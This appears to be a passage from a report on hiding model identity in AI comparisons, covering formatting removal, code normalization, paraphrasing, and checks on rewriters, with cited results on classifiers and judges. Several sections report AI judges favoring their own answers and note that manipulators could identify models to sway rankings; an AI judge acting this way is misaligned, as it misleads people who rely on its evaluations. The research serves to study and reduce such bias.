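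Blinding matters less when the aim is to discover problems. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) says the Singapore challenge addressed harmful content specific to particular cultures, which mostly Western red teaming tends to miss. If a participant gets a model to produce an ethnic stereotype, the flaw is real whether or not the participant knew which model it was. But if the organizers ranked the models by the number of flaws found in each, it would again matter who had attacked which model.

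## Hiding style by rewriting the answers

Random assignment protects a red-team competition even when attackers recognize the models, but a rater who recognizes a model can still vote for it, and style control cannot subtract those votes afterward. Organizers can instead use style normalization, which changes the answers so that they look alike before anyone rates them. The lightest version deletes bold type and headings, and the most drastic reduces each answer to a list of claims. Heavier rewriting hides more of a model's style but also changes more of what the raters judge.

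### Removing the formatting

A short script can delete headings, bold type and bullet points without changing a word. It applies the same rules to every model's answers and removes the clues that a human reader is most likely to notice. It does little to stop a classifier from identifying the model, since Sun and colleagues found most of the signal in the choice of words. It can also make an answer harder to use, because numbered steps become a block of text and a table becomes a string of figures.

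Formatting can sway AI judges even when it doesn't reveal which model wrote an answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared Markdown and plain versions of answers with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of five AI judges preferred the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who judged the same pairs preferred it in about 34 of 60 choices (57%). Sixty choices are too few to show whether people slightly prefer Markdown or have no preference, but the four AI judges clearly preferred it more strongly than the two people did. Removing the formatting from both answers eliminates this bias, whether or not a judge can still recognize the model.

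### Normalizing code

A script can change computer code much more thoroughly, because the organizer can run the program to check that it still works. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) did this with AI models' solutions to 257 short Python exercises. Their script deleted comments, documentation and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds). It also gave local variables neutral names such as v0 and v1, and standardized the layout. For the five main models, every solution that had passed its tests still passed.

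Before normalization, GPT-5 picked out its own solution 81.9% of the time when it was paired with one by Grok 4 Fast. Afterward it was right 45.2% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers repeated twelve recognition tests on normalized code, and ten gave results between 44% and 58%, where chance is 50%. In the other two, differences in length that the script had left in place misled the AI models. But a trained classifier could distinguish GPT-5's normalized solutions from those of other models with 93% to 96% accuracy. This kind of normalization can therefore keep an AI judge from recognizing a model, but it can't keep a manipulator who has training samples from doing so.

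For some pairs of models, 26% to 33% of the solutions became identical after rewriting. These solutions had differed only in style, so a judge who cares only about what the code does should call them ties.

### Telling every model how to write

An organizer can also ask every model for plain text of a certain length. This avoids the mistakes a second model could introduce by rewriting the answers. The developer of the website that compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 used this method. It makes models look more alike to a casual reader, but in the tests by Sun and colleagues, a classifier still identified the right model more than 90% of the time.

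The instruction also changes what the comparison measures. A 100-word limit may force a model to leave out a warning that would have improved its answer. A model that ignores the limit gets more room than its rivals, and its long answers may reveal which model wrote them. The method works best when real users would give the same instruction, for example when comparing models for writing short product descriptions.

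### Paraphrases, translations and summaries

To change the wording itself, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite every answer. They then trained a new classifier on the rewritten texts and measured how often it identified which model had written the original answer.

| What the classifier received | Five chatbots | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| A paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
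| A Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Nothing (chance) | 20% | 25% |

A Chinese translation contains hardly any of the original English words, so word choice cannot be the only thing that distinguishes the models. A faithful paraphrase or translation keeps an answer's points, their order and the amount of detail. Sun and colleagues had an AI model describe the differences, and according to its description, ChatGPT gave background and in-depth explanations while Claude concentrated on the essentials. A rewriter can't remove that difference without adding or deleting content.

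Some layout may also have survived, because GPT-4o mini was not told to remove headings or lists. But layout cannot be the whole explanation, since the classifier built by Modarres and colleagues still did far better than chance on paraphrases that had no formatting.

These classifiers were trained on rewritten answers, so they show what a manipulator who knows the organizer's rewriting method could do. A detector built for unedited text can do much worse. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) cites a test in which paraphrasing reduced the share of AI texts that one detector caught from 70.3% to 4.6%. That detector only had to tell AI from human writing, but a classifier that identifies models could have the same weakness. An organizer who tests a normalization method only against a classifier that wasn't trained on rewritten answers may therefore greatly overestimate how well the method works.

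Summaries hide the model better because they leave out most of the detail, but the classifier's accuracy was still well above chance. A summary is the closest thing to a list of claims among the methods that Sun and colleagues tested. A list would also remove transitions, tone and, if the organizer shuffles it, the order of the points. It would still show which points the model made and how many. Raters could use such a list to check an answer about tax law, but not to judge whether an email is tactful.

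For questions with a short answer, an organizer can standardize everything except the answer. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a model first responds to the question in its usual way. GPT-4.1 then rewrites that response once for each of the two candidate answers, keeping the phrasing, so the two texts should differ only in the answer. This suits questions such as whether a statement is true, but it would not work for an essay, which has no short answer to replace.

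### One answer at two levels

Suppose a user asks how to keep basil fresh, and a model with ChatGPT's 2024 habits replies:

> Certainly! Here's how to keep basil fresh:
>
> **Storing basil**
>
> 1. **Trim the stems:** Cut half an inch off the ends, as you would with flowers.
> 2. **Add water:** Stand the stems in a container such as a tall glass.
> 3. **Avoid the fridge:** Cold turns the leaves black.
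>
> Overall, basil stored this way lasts about a week.

A script that removes the formatting leaves this:

> Certainly! Here's how to keep basil fresh: Storing basil. Trim the stems: Cut half an inch off the ends, as you would with flowers. Add water: Stand the stems in a container such as a tall glass. Avoid the fridge: Cold turns the leaves black. Overall, basil stored this way lasts about a week.

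The bold labels and numbers have gone, but "Certainly!", "such as" and "Overall" are all still there, and so is the habit of starting each tip with a label and a colon. A reader who knows ChatGPT could still recognize it. Next, another model paraphrases the answer:

> Snip a little off the basil stems, as you would with cut flowers, and stand them in a tall glass of water. Leave the glass on the counter, because cold blackens the leaves. The basil should stay fresh for about a week.

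The paraphrase has removed the stock phrases too. Only the content remains: three tips in the same order, a comparison with flowers, a reason for the last tip and an estimate at the end. A human reader would probably not recognize ChatGPT from these, but a classifier might if ChatGPT tends to choose and arrange its points in this way. The paraphrase has also changed the advice slightly, replacing "half an inch" with "a little" and adding the counter.

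### When the content gives the author away

Desai and colleagues tested paraphrasing on texts by human authors, not by AI models. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to disguise the author's style and preserve the content. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon then tried to name the author without a list of candidates.

| Kind of text | Model naming the author | Original | Paraphrased |
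|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both | about 41% | about 15% |
| Public peer reviews | Both | 21–24% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Short stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Paraphrasing worked well on private reviews but did little for papers, probably because a paper's subject helps identify its authors. In a separate test on 34 papers, Opus 5.5 was given only the title and abstract and asked to name two researchers who worked on the problem. For 53% of the papers, at least one of the two was an author. Paraphrasing also did little to protect writers who were very familiar to Opus 5.5. Of 34 stories by such writers, it named the right author for 32 before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterward.

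A chatbot has no research specialty, so we can't infer from these percentages how well paraphrasing would hide a chatbot's identity. But AI models also differ in how they organize a text. Madler had five models write company blog posts from the same briefs, which he had derived from 2,250 posts by people. Another model answered questions about each post's structure, such as whether it states its main point before the first section and how it ends. A classifier given 176 such features, and no information about wording, identified the right source 68.6% of the time. Chance was 16.7%, since the source could be any of the five models or a human. Human posts were by far the easiest to identify, so accuracy on the AI posts alone was roughly 63%.

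Madler also had each model reword its own posts phrase by phrase while keeping every claim. About 73% of the original 13-word sequences disappeared, but the classifier could still tell human from AI posts almost as well as before, with an F1 score of 96.1% instead of 97.0%. Madler did not report how well it could tell the five models apart after rewording. It probably still could to some extent, because the rewording changed few of the structural features. After rewording, 16.0% of the annotating model's answers about these features changed, but 10.9% changed even when it scored the same posts twice.

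### Rewriting as a cure for self-preference

If AI judges favor their own answers because they recognize them, disguising those answers should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right.

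In the first experiment, a separate model replaced just two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. The results for four of the judges were:

| Judge | Votes for the rival's right answer, before → after | Recognition of its own answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
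| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The judges made fewer mistakes in their own favor, by 3 to 7 percentage points. Lower quality is unlikely to explain this, since human raters found no difference between the original and altered answers in 2,500 comparisons. Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. But Mistral improved the most, even though it rarely recognized its own answers before they were altered. The synonyms may instead have made the text less familiar to the judge, which would reduce a preference for familiar wording without involving recognition.

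Changing only the judge's answer also puts that answer at a disadvantage when it is right. With those cases included, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell by up to 2.8 points for the other three.

Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise, having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer to put both answers in the judge's own style. The judges then recognized their own answers more often and made more mistakes in their own favor. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to judges choosing the answer they agree with once the style is the same. Rewriting can't hide which answer a judge agrees with unless it changes what the answer says. The paraphrase might also have weakened the explanation in the rival's answer, which would have had the same effect.

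Style still mattered to the stronger judges. When Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct option with an explanation the judge had written, three of the five judges became more likely to choose that option.

There may have been little self-preference for rewriting to remove. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the reading test with three judges, using other models' wrong answers as a control. Two judges showed no self-preference, and the third, Llama 4 Scout, voted for its own wrong answers only 6.5 points more often than for other models' wrong answers.

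Rewriting has also worked on code. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solutions over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Haiku's 63.4% of the time. Rewriting the solutions with Barkhordar and Thapa's script changed this gap from 11.8 points to −1.1. Haiku also favored well-documented code when it compared two other models' solutions, so the script probably removed Haiku's preference for a style rather than for its own work. The cause matters little to someone organizing a comparison if the bias disappears.

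### What a rewriter can distort

A rewriter that knows the subject may correct mistakes. Suppose model A makes a factual error in 10% of its answers and model B in 30%. If the rewriter silently fixes half of these errors, the rates fall to 5% and 15%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. B then looks more reliable than it is.

It can also introduce mistakes. An AI judge found that 98.2% of Madler's reworded posts kept every claim, and the rest differed only in single details. In a battle, two answers have to survive the rewriting. If each has a 98.2% chance, the probability that at least one changes is

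1 − 0.982² = 0.036

So the rewriter would alter the content of at least one answer in about 3.6% of battles. If it damages all models' answers equally often, most of the effect cancels out. But the rewriter may leave answers in its own style almost untouched and make larger changes to the rest, with more chances to damage them. Models that write like the rewriter would then have an advantage.

Paraphrasing also replaces one recognizable style with another. Barkhordar and Thapa cite a finding by Tripto and colleagues that paraphrasing makes the original author harder to identify but leaves the paraphraser's own style on the text. A rewriter that writes clearly will hide a real weakness in a confusing answer, and one that writes in a neutral tone will remove the warmth that many people liked in GPT-4o. A ranking of paraphrased answers can help a company that only wants correct information,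 but not someone who wants to know which chatbot is more pleasant to talk to.

### Keeping the rewriter in check

An organizer can check what the rewriting changed by having one group of people rate the original answers and another rate the rewritten ones. Suppose model A beats model B in 58% of the original comparisons and 52% of the rewritten ones. The difference could come from A's style, from raters who recognized A, or from the rewriter's mistakes.

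Repeating the comparison with rewriters from several companies helps separate these causes. If A wins about 52% with all of them, the result probably doesn't depend on one rewriter's habits. If A wins 47% with one and 57% with another, the choice of rewriter has too much influence. But using several rewriters would not solve every problem, because they might all correct the same well-known mistakes.

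The organizer should also check that each rewritten answer makes the same claims as the original. This is easy for code. Mahbub and Feng, for example, restyled programs and discarded the 2% whose output changed. For prose, a person or a separate AI model has to compare the two versions and reject any rewrite that fixes an error or adds one, since either would distort the comparison between models.

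Rating both versions can also show that style was not the problem. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 solutions by human students that an AI judge had badly misgraded, standardizing the format but keeping the reasoning. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them, so it evidently had more trouble with the reasoning than with the presentation.

### Testing a normalization method

Before using a normalization method, an organizer should measure how well it hides the models and how far it changes the ratings.

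For the first measurement, the organizer normalizes sample answers from every model, trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on answers to other prompts. The classifier must be strong, because a method that defeats word counts may still fail against a better detector, such as the one in *InterPol*. If the main worry is that honest raters will recognize the models, the organizer should also ask people to guess which model wrote each answer, then calculate a blinding index from their guesses.

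For the second measurement, two groups of raters compare the same pairs of answers, one group seeing the originals and the other the normalized versions. The organizer then counts how often the groups prefer the same model. Because people disagree even about identical texts, a third group should rate the originals as well to provide a baseline. Invented results for a comparison of two models might look like this:

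| What the other group sees | Accuracy of the classifier | Agreement with the group that saw the originals |
|---|---|---|
| The originals | 97% | 75% |
| Answers without formatting | 95% | 74% |
| Paraphrases | 90% | 70% |
| Lists of claims | 60% | 55% |

Chance is 50% in both columns. In this example, paraphrasing lowers agreement by 5 points and barely hides which model wrote each answer. Lists of claims hide this much better, but the raters' choices are only weakly related to what people thought of the original answers.

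Agreement can fall even when the rewriting works. If some raters voted for a model because they recognized it, successful normalization should change their votes. To check whether the rewriting has done damage, the organizer can include questions with known correct answers. If raters choose the correct answer more often after normalization, it has probably removed a bias. If they choose it less often, the rewriting has probably removed or obscured something they needed to judge the answers.
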